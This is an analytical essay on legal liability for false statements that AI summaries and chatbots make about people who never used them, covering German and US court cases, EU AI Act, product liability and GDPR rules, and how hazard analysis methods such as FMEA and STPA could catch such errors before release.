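In January 2026 someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with "Betrugsmasche", German for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed features of the supposed scam and advised readers on how to refuse payment. It linked to a law firm's warning that was about other companies and did not mention the publisher.

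The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction, and on 28 May the Munich regional court granted most of it (LG München I, 2026). Google had pointed to real customer complaints about late deliveries and unjustified reminders. But the court found that no linked page connected the publisher to the other companies or said it frequently changed its name. It concluded that the overview was Google's own statement.

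German law distinguishes between someone who directly infringes another's rights and someone who only contributes to the infringement. An ordinary search engine counts as a contributor. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation. The judges reasoned that no search company could check the whole web in advance and that the internet would be unusable without search.

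The Munich court thought neither reason applied to overviews, because people don't need them to use the internet and Google can check them, at least by comparing each overview with the pages it is based on. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports another reason from the judgment. If the false claim appears only in the overview, the publisher cannot sue the linked websites, so treating Google as a mere search engine could leave nobody responsible.

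The court could have ruled differently. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which Google's autocomplete had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who typed a businessman's name. It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google did not have to check them in advance and its duty began only when it learned of a violation. A higher court could treat overviews the same way. The best argument against this is that an autocomplete suggestion is a pair of search terms, which a reader can interpret in several ways, whereas the overview stated in full sentences that the publisher was running a scam.

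The judgment is also limited because the publisher requested an injunction. German courts can order someone to stop infringing another's rights whether or not they were at fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless or could have foreseen the error. A claim for damages would normally require fault. The injunction is preliminary, and Google announced that it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

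In an earlier German case, in September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused an injunction to plastic surgeons who objected to a Google AI Overview about a medical procedure. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court did not find the text false when read in full, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for overviews that were objectively wrong. The overview described a procedure, not a person, so the case is only indirectly relevant to defamation.

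In the United States, the argument about whose words an AI's statements are usually concerns Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Volokh and Bambauer argue that it does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's claim, so that ruling does not settle the question.

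The Munich court's reasoning would best fit a summary that adds a crime no source mentions. It would also fit a mistranslation fairly well, because the person the product attributes the words to never wrote them. The reasoning is weakest for a faithful summary of a false newspaper article, since the person described can sue the newspaper.

### Can a disclaimer defeat the claim of someone who never saw it?

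A clause in which users agree not to rely on an AI's output does not bind a non-user, but a warning to users can still affect a non-user's defamation claim, because defamation depends partly on how readers understand a statement. If a warning leads every reader not to take the output as fact, it may defeat the claim of the person described, even if that person never saw it. Something like this happened to Walters, whose claim failed partly because of warnings to Riehl.

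Google made the same argument against Keene. It said that all AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes", and that readers could easily check the linked page. Keene replied that his lawyers had run test searches and seen no such notice. Judge Durkin left that dispute for later, but he rejected the comparison with Walters. Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce work for him and had received many signs that the result was unreliable. The judge thought that someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts, and that the link to Wikipedia makes the overview more believable because the overview appears to summarise the Wikipedia page.

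The Munich court took a similar view of links and labels. According to PPC Land, it relied on the German legal idea of the front-page reader, who sees only the headline. A newspaper can't defend a false headline by pointing out that the article corrects it. A Google user who reads in an overview that a publisher runs scams has no more reason to investigate than the front-page reader does, especially when nothing in the overview suggests it might be wrong.

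Judge Adams did not decide what legal effect Google's warnings had. She had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. She noted that the Georgia court had counted Riehl's disbelief of the output against Walters, but that Delaware law does not require a claimant to prove that anyone believed the statement.

These rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the Georgia court considered what one experienced and suspicious user understood, while the other courts considered ordinary people who had searched for a name. Most minor AI tasks are closer to the second situation. Someone glancing at a phone alert has not chosen to consult a chatbot and may not think of the text as an AI's work.

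Giving disclaimers much weight also has a practical problem. If a short disclaimer were enough to defeat a claim, every developer would add one and no claim could succeed, however careless the developer had been. Eric Goldman's blog observes that such lawsuits would then be moot. Volokh argues, in a post collected in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know it may well be wrong. A man can still lose a job because someone said, "I could be mistaken, but I heard he was arrested for theft."

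People who read AI-generated text may also never see the warning that came with it. An officer who uses AI to draft a police report knows how the software works, but the prosecutor who later reads the report may not. If someone copies a false accusation from a meeting summary into an email, the recipients will see it without the warning. American courts have traditionally held that the original publisher can be responsible for repetition it should have expected. None of the rulings in this section applied that principle to AI output, but someone named in such an email would have an obvious argument for doing so.

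### What changes after a complaint

Before anyone complains, a developer knows only that some summaries will contain false accusations, though it may have measured how often. After a complaint, it may know that its product is making a false claim about a particular person. The difference matters most to public figures, because knowing the general risk is unlikely to prove actual malice.

Walters had shown only that OpenAI could foresee false output in general. Judge Adams noted that he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the output Riehl received would probably be false. Starbuck alleges much more, since every output he is suing over came after his letters to Google's legal department. Judge Adams described one way Starbuck might prove his case, which is to show that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI, who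 could have corrected it and did nothing.

The plaintiff still has a lot to prove. Neither side had given the judge the letters, so she did not know which statements the letters mentioned. Google also argued that its lawyers were not responsible for the outputs. The judge was not convinced, because many people work together to manage an AI product and there is hardly any law on the subject. Volokh had likewise thought that publishing the statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew they were false might be enough for actual malice.

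Keene had complained three times by the summer of 2025, and says Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the changes he made to his lawsuit in October 2026. He alleges that the overview about the life sentence reappeared in June 2026, and that another described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September, two weeks after the judge's ruling. The allegations are unproven, and Google had not yet responded to them. Because the court treats Keene as a limited-purpose public figure, what Google did after he complained may decide the case.

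The Munich dispute shows how slowly a complaint can get through. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 and also emailed the letter. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The text later changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the original text.

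Even a quick correction may not solve the problem, because a model can express the same falsehood in many ways or replace it with a new one. The 22 outputs about Starbuck contain many different accusations, and the later ones about Keene differ from those he first reported. If Google had blocked only the exact sentences in their complaints, it would have missed most of the later statements. But it would have known that its model repeatedly invented crimes about these two men, and it could have stopped the model from generating statements about their criminal records until it found the cause.

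Courts have not yet decided whether knowing about a model's earlier false statements amounts to actual malice. The standard traditionally concerns the particular statement at issue, and a company may know that its model made a false claim about a man's marriage without knowing that a new claim about a shooting is false. Google has argued that strangers who questioned Starbuck may have read claims that his letters did not mention. However, actual malice also includes recklessness, and a publisher has good reason to doubt a new accusation after several false ones against the same person.

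Developers can fairly object to the idea that every complaint gives them knowledge of a false statement, because people also complain about true ones. A company that removed everything people disputed would help dishonest businesses hide their records. In Munich, Google argued that it could not know whether the publisher was connected to the other companies. This is a serious problem when a complaint disputes what really happened, but a much smaller one when it says that a summary is unsupported. To check Keene's complaint, someone at Google needed only to open the Wikipedia page and see that it did not mention a life sentence.

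Rules that depend on notice do little for most non-users, who cannot complain about a summary they have never seen. But many are private people, who in most states need to prove only negligence, which does not require a complaint. None of the American rulings shows how courts would apply that standard to an AI summary, since Walters presented no evidence of negligence and both Starbuck and Keene have to prove actual malice.

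A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may provide the first real test. The company sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled their contracts, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota court because Google had missed a deadline, without deciding whether Google was liable. If the Minnesota court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company can try to identify a precaution that Google should have taken, which Walters did not do. It could argue, for example, that Google should have checked the pages an overview cites before letting it state that someone is being sued.

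## How EU law separates minor AI tasks from risky ones

A defamation claim is based on a false statement, but three EU laws use other tests. Under the AI Act, a developer's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a claim depends on the kind of loss the product caused. Data protection law covers nearly any business use of information about an identifiable person and requires that information to be accurate. The first two laws largely don't cover consumer news summaries, and it is still unclear how well the third works for text that a model invents.

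### Eight areas and a closed list

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a machine, and the rest because their intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers only particular uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can add to it.

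The guidelines came out in draft in May 2026 and do not bind the courts. The target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated.

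Consumer news summarisers are not on the high-risk list. The closest entry covers systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. The European Commission interprets this as covering only systems directed at that goal, so a general recommender that happens to show political posts does not qualify. A campaign's chatbot is high-risk, but a news summariser is not, because its purpose is to save readers time. The summariser could still sway more people than the chatbot if it falsely reported a candidate's arrest on the eve of a vote.

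Other minor tasks are harder to classify. A company might advertise its meeting summariser as suitable for any workplace need. Evaluating staff is listed as a high-risk use, and the European Commission would treat a broadly described product as intended for the high-risk uses it could foreseeably serve, unless the company consistently excludes them. Excluding staff evaluation in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed managers using the notes in appraisals.

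Software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings may fall outside the list, even though a mistake could help convict someone. The law enforcement entries cover assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, using lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence, predicting offending, and profiling people during investigations. Drafting a report does not clearly match any of these.

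### Small tasks inside a listed use

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that fall within a listed use, if their part in it is small enough. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the Commission's draft, with a version of each task that would not qualify.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
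| Improving finished human work | Suggesting clearer wording for a campaign text that people have written | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the case |

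The developer decides for itself whether a condition applies. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, since all of them assume that the system does not materially influence the decision. A developer does not qualify for the exemption just by adding a human reviewer or splitting a system into small modules that together shape the result.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. Such a tool would normally meet the third condition, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

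A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The document must state the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, and the condition it meets, and explain why it meets that condition and why it does not profile anyone. Regulators can ask to see the document, and can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

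A summariser would probably not qualify as preparatory. One might, for example, condense asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The Commission's draft allows indexing and linking documents, but not ranking them by value or hiding any. A summary has to leave things out, and an official with 40 files may read nothing else. The developer could reply that the full interview is still in the file and that the summary recommends nothing. This argument would be more persuasive if every sentence of the summary linked to the passage it came from.

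Only a system on the list needs an exemption, so this question does not arise for the news summariser. Its developer therefore has no duty under Article 6 to record why it thought the feature was harmless, while the developer of a tool that sorts school applications does. The conditions concern a system's role in a decision. The draft rules out any separate assessment of how much harm the system might do, so the error rate and the number of people described are not directly considered.

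The Act addresses foreseeability in Article 3(13), which defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". An example would be an employer using a news summary to check a job applicant's background. However, only developers of high-risk systems have to assess such misuse. The definition also doesn't cover the usual way these features hurt people, in which someone believes a false alert while using the product as its developer intended.

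### Labels for AI text

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure whether or not a system is high-risk. An organisation that uses AI to write or alter text, and publishes it to inform people about a matter of public interest, must disclose that it used AI. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are final but not binding, the review must include checking the facts, not just correcting the spelling.

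A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of an article about a town council on its website therefore has to label the summary or have an editor check it. In the Commission's view, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it is not published, so it needs no such label. An alert that each phone writes for its owner is closer to the chatbot's summary, even if a million phones write nearly the same alert. X's story about Klay Thompson throwing bricks would be closer to the newspaper's summary.

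A separate rule requires developers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission says summaries need this mark because they change the meaning of the original. It exempts translations, transcripts and grammar corrections as minor alterations that preserve the meaning. The exemption would cover even mistranslations that change it, such as the one that turned "good morning" into "attack them". A published translation about a public matter may still need the visible label, since the guidelines give a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label.

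A label tells readers that a machine wrote the text but does not correct it. The Commission also advises that a label should not affect whether the content is legal, which weakens any defence based on one. A non-user can complain to a regulator about a missing label, and the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Paying the fine would not oblige the company to retract what the text said about the non-user.

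### Which losses count as damage from a product

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the older rules still govern earlier products.

Software counts as a product under the directive. According to a chart by the IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association, this includes AI systems and software that runs as an online service, but not free, open-source software supplied non-commercially. Liability is strict, so a claimant only has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

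Any natural person who suffers damage can claim under the directive, including someone who never bought or used the product. A California ruling similarly let Anna Waters sue over a stranger's station wagon. Companies can't claim, so the BBC could not have used the directive against Apple, and a firm like Wolf River Electric could not have used it either.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A reader who doesn't open the original article is at least as foreseeable. Under the recitals, a warning also can't make a defective product safe, so a notice that a summary "may include mistakes" would help a developer less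 in the EU than it helped OpenAI in Georgia.

All this favours non-users, but the directive compensates people only if they suffer at least one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, apart from the product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes.

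A false accusation usually harms a person's reputation, privacy or income. None of these harms is on the list, and a recital confirms that privacy infringements and purely economic losses do not create liability by themselves. They may matter once there is listed damage. For example, someone who became clinically depressed because of a false alert could claim for the illness and the wages lost because of it, but someone who lost the same wages without becoming ill could not claim.

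Even a claim for an injury would face a further obstacle, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a false summary is likewise only bad information. Software is probably different, because producing the text is what the product does, whereas the newspaper was not defective as a printed object.

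### Accuracy, and a Norwegian father

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data is processed, whether or not they use the product. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, called the controller, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The person the data describes can ask for a correction, complain to a regulator, and claim compensation for distress as well as lost money. The GDPR can therefore cover the losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

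Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that none of this had happened, but that the story got the number and sex of his children and his home town right. These true details made the false story more believable and easier to connect to him. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes his worry that some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

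On 20 March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle. Holmen wanted the regulator to fine the company. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, his side argued that a developer cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may be untrue.

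OpenAI responded that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search, and noyb accepted that the newer version no longer called him a murderer. The regulator does not appear to have published a decision, so the complaint changed no law, and the answer improved because of a general update to the product.

European regulators have given some support to the argument about disclaimers. In 2024 their joint taskforce on ChatGPT concluded that warning users about errors is useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It is harder to say how OpenAI could correct a false claim about Holmen, because the chatbot has no file on him containing a sentence to delete. Hamburg's data protection authority argued the same year that a language model does not itself store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

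The principle is easier to apply to a summariser, because checking the summary against its source is a fairly obvious reasonable step. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's overviews. Correcting an error afterwards is harder, because by the time the person described in an alert complains, it has usually disappeared from readers' phones but they still remember what it said.

The GDPR also requires some planning. Under Article 35, a controller has to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always require one:

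- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them;
- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records;
- large-scale monitoring of public places.

Unlike the AI Act's list, this list only gives examples. Guidance from European regulators gives nine warning signs and suggests that two are usually enough to require an assessment. A news summariser on millions of phones would show at least three, because it uses new technology, operates on a large scale and handles some stories about crime, health or sexuality. Newspapers have already published those stories, so the added risk comes largely from inaccurate summaries.

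### One false alert under three laws

Suppose a company releases a feature in January 2027 that shortens news alerts on people's phones. A local newspaper reports that a teacher testified at a colleague's trial for assault. The feature shortens this to a statement that she is on trial for assault. A parent sees the alert and tells the school, which suspends the teacher without pay for two months.

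| Law | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The company must put a machine-readable mark in the text | It needs no risk assessment, probably no visible label, and no way for her to get a correction |
| Product Liability Directive | She could perhaps claim if the episode caused a recognised psychological illness | Her lost pay and damaged reputation |
| GDPR | The company must take reasonable steps towards accuracy, and probably had to assess the risk before release. She can claim for lost pay and distress | She has to find out about the alert, and the company may deny that it controlled the data |

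The company's denial would be strongest if the model ran entirely on the phone. The company could then argue that it supplied a tool and never received the newspaper's alert or the summary. The parent has no duties under the GDPR, which does not apply to purely personal activities. But the company chose the model, wrote its instructions and perhaps switched the feature on by default, so it arguably decided how and why the phone processed the teacher's name. If the company won this argument, running the model on the phone would give its users the most privacy but leave the teacher with the least protection.

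Small changes to the facts would make the other two laws apply. If the newspaper had published the same summary on its website, it would have had to label the summary or have someone check the facts, and a competent check would have caught the error. If the company had sold the tool to schools for evaluating teachers, the tool would be high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027. If the feature had summarised medical records and left out an allergy, a patient who had a severe reaction could try a product liability claim.

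Of these duties, only the impact assessment would make the company consider the teacher before the feature, as released, hurt anyone, and only if the company counted people in the news among those at risk. If it assessed only what the feature does with its own users' messages and settings, it could finish the assessment without considering someone like her.

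## Hazard analysis: finding the ways a feature can hurt a non-user

An impact assessment is less likely to overlook non-users if it follows a systematic method. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical equipment use one called hazard analysis. Before release, they list the ways a design could hurt people, including people who never use it. They developed it to prevent physical accidents, but most of its steps also work for harms such as a false sentence about a stranger.

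### Hazards, harms and foreseeable misuse

The usual definitions come from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards for any kind of product. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, uses almost identical definitions. The table applies these definitions to the teacher whom an alert falsely described as on trial for assault.

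| Term | Meaning | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A summary that falsely accuses her |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The summary appears on the phone of a parent at her school |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment | Her suspension without pay, which this definition does not cover |
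| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use that the supplier did not intend, but that readily predictable behaviour can lead to | The parent posts a screenshot of the alert in a public group |

A hazard becomes a hazardous situation when someone is exposed to it. The false summary will probably never affect the teacher if it appears only on a phone in another country.

The definition of harm is too narrow for a summariser, because it leaves out reputation, income and relationships. A team that followed it literally would find few hazards apart from cases like a medical summary that omits an allergy. The team should extend the definition to any damage an adverse statement can do. The standards are much better on whom to consider. ISO/IEC's guide tells designers to identify both the likely users and "others affected by the product", and ISO's medical standard covers injury to the patient, the user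 and other people.

Some engineers would not call a false sentence a hazard. ISO 14971 gives incorrect information as an example of one, but the Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, objects that information cannot harm anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. That is clearly right when a display shows the wrong dose, because the drug does the damage. It is less clear for reputation, since people believing the sentence is part of the damage. The guide's advice to write out the whole chain is good in both cases. Someone has to see the alert, believe it and usually act on it, and a developer may be able to intervene at any of these points.

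Posting a screenshot of an alert is arguably misuse, but people do it often. ISO/IEC expects designers to plan for predictable behaviour even when suppliers consider it misuse.

### How a feature can do harm without malfunctioning

A product can be hazardous without a malfunction, such as a broken part or a crashed program. A sharp kitchen knife is a hazard even when it works as it should.

Many language model errors also happen without a malfunction, so an engineer looking for a fault would find nothing to repair. For example, a phone may display a false accusation even though the software ran normally and the model produced a fluent line of the right length.

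ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies" in cars that rely on sensors and complex software to interpret their surroundings. For example, a working camera can miss a pedestrian because the sun is low. A separate standard covers faults in the electronics.

An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. Suppose a model is asked to write a short, clear line and fails to distinguish an accusation from a conviction. The specification was insufficient if the developer's instructions never mentioned the distinction, and the performance was insufficient if they did. The developer can correct the specification by rewriting the instructions, but correcting poor performance may require a different model or a restriction on what the feature summarises.

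Teams that follow the standard also look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which an insufficiency becomes dangerous. For a summariser, these could include two unrelated alerts arriving together, or a match report full of violent verbs. The standard treats known and unknown scenarios separately. A developer can write tests for the conditions it knows about, and can estimate how many it has missed by running the model on a large random sample of real alerts and looking for unexpected errors.

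The standard covers road vehicles, and it is easier to specify that a car should not hit a pedestrian than to specify what makes a summary fair. But the distinction is useful beyond cars. Guidance from ISO (2020) on applying ISO 14971 likewise distinguishes hazardous situations caused by faults from hazardous situations in general. A company that treats only malfunctions as safety problems may classify a false accusation as a quality problem, like clumsy wording.

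### Failure mode and effects analysis: how each function can go wrong

Engineers began using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on military equipment in the 1940s. A team lists everything a product should do, then asks how each function could fail, what effect the failure would have, what might cause it and how the team could detect it. The team then normally scores the failures to decide which to deal with first.

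In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA to software that generates images from text. They considered whether each function could stop working, work only partly, do too much or do something unintended.

The same prompts work for a feature that combines several news alerts into one line on a phone. If the feature stops working, the phone shows the original alerts. The user would notice this failure first, but it is the safest for the people in the news. Partial and unintended failures are more dangerous to them because the feature still appears to work. The table gives some examples with invented names.

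| What the feature should do | How it can fail | Example | Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep stories separate | It merges two stories | "Councillor Hill opens library" and "Man charged with arson" become "Councillor Hill charged with arson" | The model receives all the alerts as one block of text | Pair alerts that name someone with unrelated crime stories |
| Preserve who did what | It swaps subject and object | "Mayor accuses builder of bribery" becomes "Builder accuses mayor of bribery" | The model loses track of the roles when it rewords the headline | Run each story twice, with the roles reversed |
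| Preserve the legal stage | It reports a warrant as an arrest | "Court issues warrant for banker Cole" becomes "Banker Cole arrested" | The model adds the step that usually follows | Use alerts about warrants, charges and acquittals |
| Recognise figurative speech | It takes a figure of speech literally | "Okafor murders City's defence" becomes "Okafor accused of murder" | The alert does not mention that it is about football | Use match reports and jokes about real people |
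| Identify the right person | It accuses someone else in the story | "Doctor at Lane's clinic struck off" becomes "Dr Lane struck off" | Lane's is the only name in the alert | Use stories that name only a bystander |

The causes are guesses until the developer tests them. For example, if the model stops merging stories when it summarises one alert at a time, the guess about the block of text was probably right.

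The effect column needs care, because a team can easily fill it in from the user's point of view. In the image study, one failure was that an artist might choose pictures that could harm an audience. Rismani and colleagues recorded the effect as the artist's dissatisfaction with the pictures. They listed user testing and reporting as the control, and for several other failures they listed monitoring user feedback. These entries were only illustrative, but a summariser's developer could make the same mistake by recording the effect of "Banker Cole arrested" as a misinformed reader and leaving out the harm to Cole.

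A simple remedy is to split the column into one for users and one for non-users. In the row about Cole, the user column would record that a reader is briefly misinformed, and the non-user column would record that a banker may lose clients or her job. The publisher also belongs in the non-user column, because its name appears above the false report.

### System-theoretic process analysis: who controls what

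System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is based on a theory of accidents that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. She argued that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact, so an accident can happen even if every part works. In STPA's four steps, analysts therefore start from what people could lose and look for places where nobody has enough control to prevent the loss.

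The first step is to list the losses and hazards. A loss occurs when something a person values is damaged or disregarded. With the news summariser, the person in the story could lose their job, safety or friends. The publisher could lose its readers' trust, and the reader could come to believe something false.

The team then identifies hazards within the part of the system it can control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put a fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's. Similarly, a developer can control what a phone displays, but not what a parent tells the school. One hazard is therefore that the phone displays an unsupported negative statement about an identifiable person. Another is that the developer takes no action after someone discovers the statement is false.

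The second step is to map who controls what. Engineers usually draw this as a diagram, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The table gives the same information for the summariser.

| Who | What they control | How they learn that a summary is false | How they can tell the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its instructions and the apps it covers | From tests, user reports and news coverage | Does not arise |
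| Phone's owner | Whether summaries are on | By opening the article | With a report button |
| Publisher | The wording of the original alert | From readers' screenshots | By writing a letter or going to the press |
| Person in the story | Nothing | Only if someone tells them | The feature gives them no way to |

**3. Look for unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. The developer of the summariser could make all of these mistakes:

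- it updates the model and does not repeat its tests on crime stories;
- it extends the feature to local news, where most of the people named are private individuals;
- it withdraws summaries of crime stories weeks after learning of a serious error;
- it removes a filter as soon as journalists lose interest.

**4. Explain how each unsafe action could happen.** Suppose the developer leaves the feature on for crime stories even though it regularly accuses people falsely. The developer may believe that such errors are rare because it receives few complaints. But as the table shows, the person with the strongest reason to complain has no way to do so. This missing feedback path from the non-user to the developer leads to two requirements. People who don't use the product must be able to report an error, and the developer must look for errors without waiting for a report.

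The publisher may also be wrong about what readers see. If a newspaper sends an alert reading "We wrongly reported that Cole had been arrested", the feature could shorten it to "Cole arrested". The summary would repeat the false report, while the newspaper believed its readers had seen the correction. The developer could prevent this by not summarizing corrections.

Rismani and colleagues add another kind of explanation for AI systems, in which the system is retrained, updated or used more widely and the existing safeguards no longer cover it. For example, if the summariser were extended to local news, tests based on national stories would contain mostly politicians and celebrities, and the model might make different mistakes about people it has no information on.

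### What each method missed

The FMEA listed five specific language errors and a test for each. In the STPA, all five were the same hazard, an unsupported adverse statement. A team that used only STPA would know to test the summaries, but not to try reversing the subject and object of a headline.

The STPA found the missing feedback path, the late withdrawal and the correction that repeats an accusation. The FMEA missed these because it started with a list of the feature's language functions, and a missing complaints channel would not appear on such a list.

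A careful team could have found more with either method. If it had listed "receive reports of errors" as a function in the FMEA, it might have noticed that only phone owners could report one. In the last step of the STPA, it could have examined how the model gets a headline wrong. In practice, the methods differ in what they prompt people to consider. Rismani and colleagues found a similar overlap in their study of image generators. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, but only the STPA showed that the staff responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use.

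Newer versions of FMEA address some of this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes one that includes organisational causes, such as unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes. Checking for these causes would help a company deal with complaints it has received, but the person in the news story must first be able to complain.

In the image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to one stage of the product, so using both would take about three working days. That is little time for a feature on millions of phones, though a small company could not do it for every feature. STPA should come first, because changing who controls what is usually harder than fixing a single component.

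### Do these methods work for machine learning?

Much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre or a new surgical technique as the example, and then about ten discussing it.

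Most participants thought the methods would add structure to work they were doing inconsistently. They noticed that FMEA does not prompt a team to consider the social setting, and several wanted it to cover whom a failure would affect. They liked that STPA starts with people and losses, but worried that its control and feedback diagrams would oversimplify human relationships. One product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

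These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues discuss an earlier interview study with eight practitioners, which concluded more pessimistically that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

The participants also questioned whether either method could handle a model with many possible uses. This is a serious problem for a general chatbot but a smaller one for most minor tasks. For example, the developer of an alert summariser knows what text goes in, where the output appears and roughly who will read it.

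The 2023 image study went further and did both analyses. The researchers looked at how developers prepare training data, how they combine a model with filters, and how a film-maker uses the result. Across the three stages, they listed 47 possible failures with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. They did not need to know how the model worked internally, so their approach has outlasted the image generators of the time.

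However, the study could not show that the hazards it found were real or important. The researchers compared their lists with published work, but predictions of failures that haven't happened yet are hard to check. They also did the analyses themselves, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

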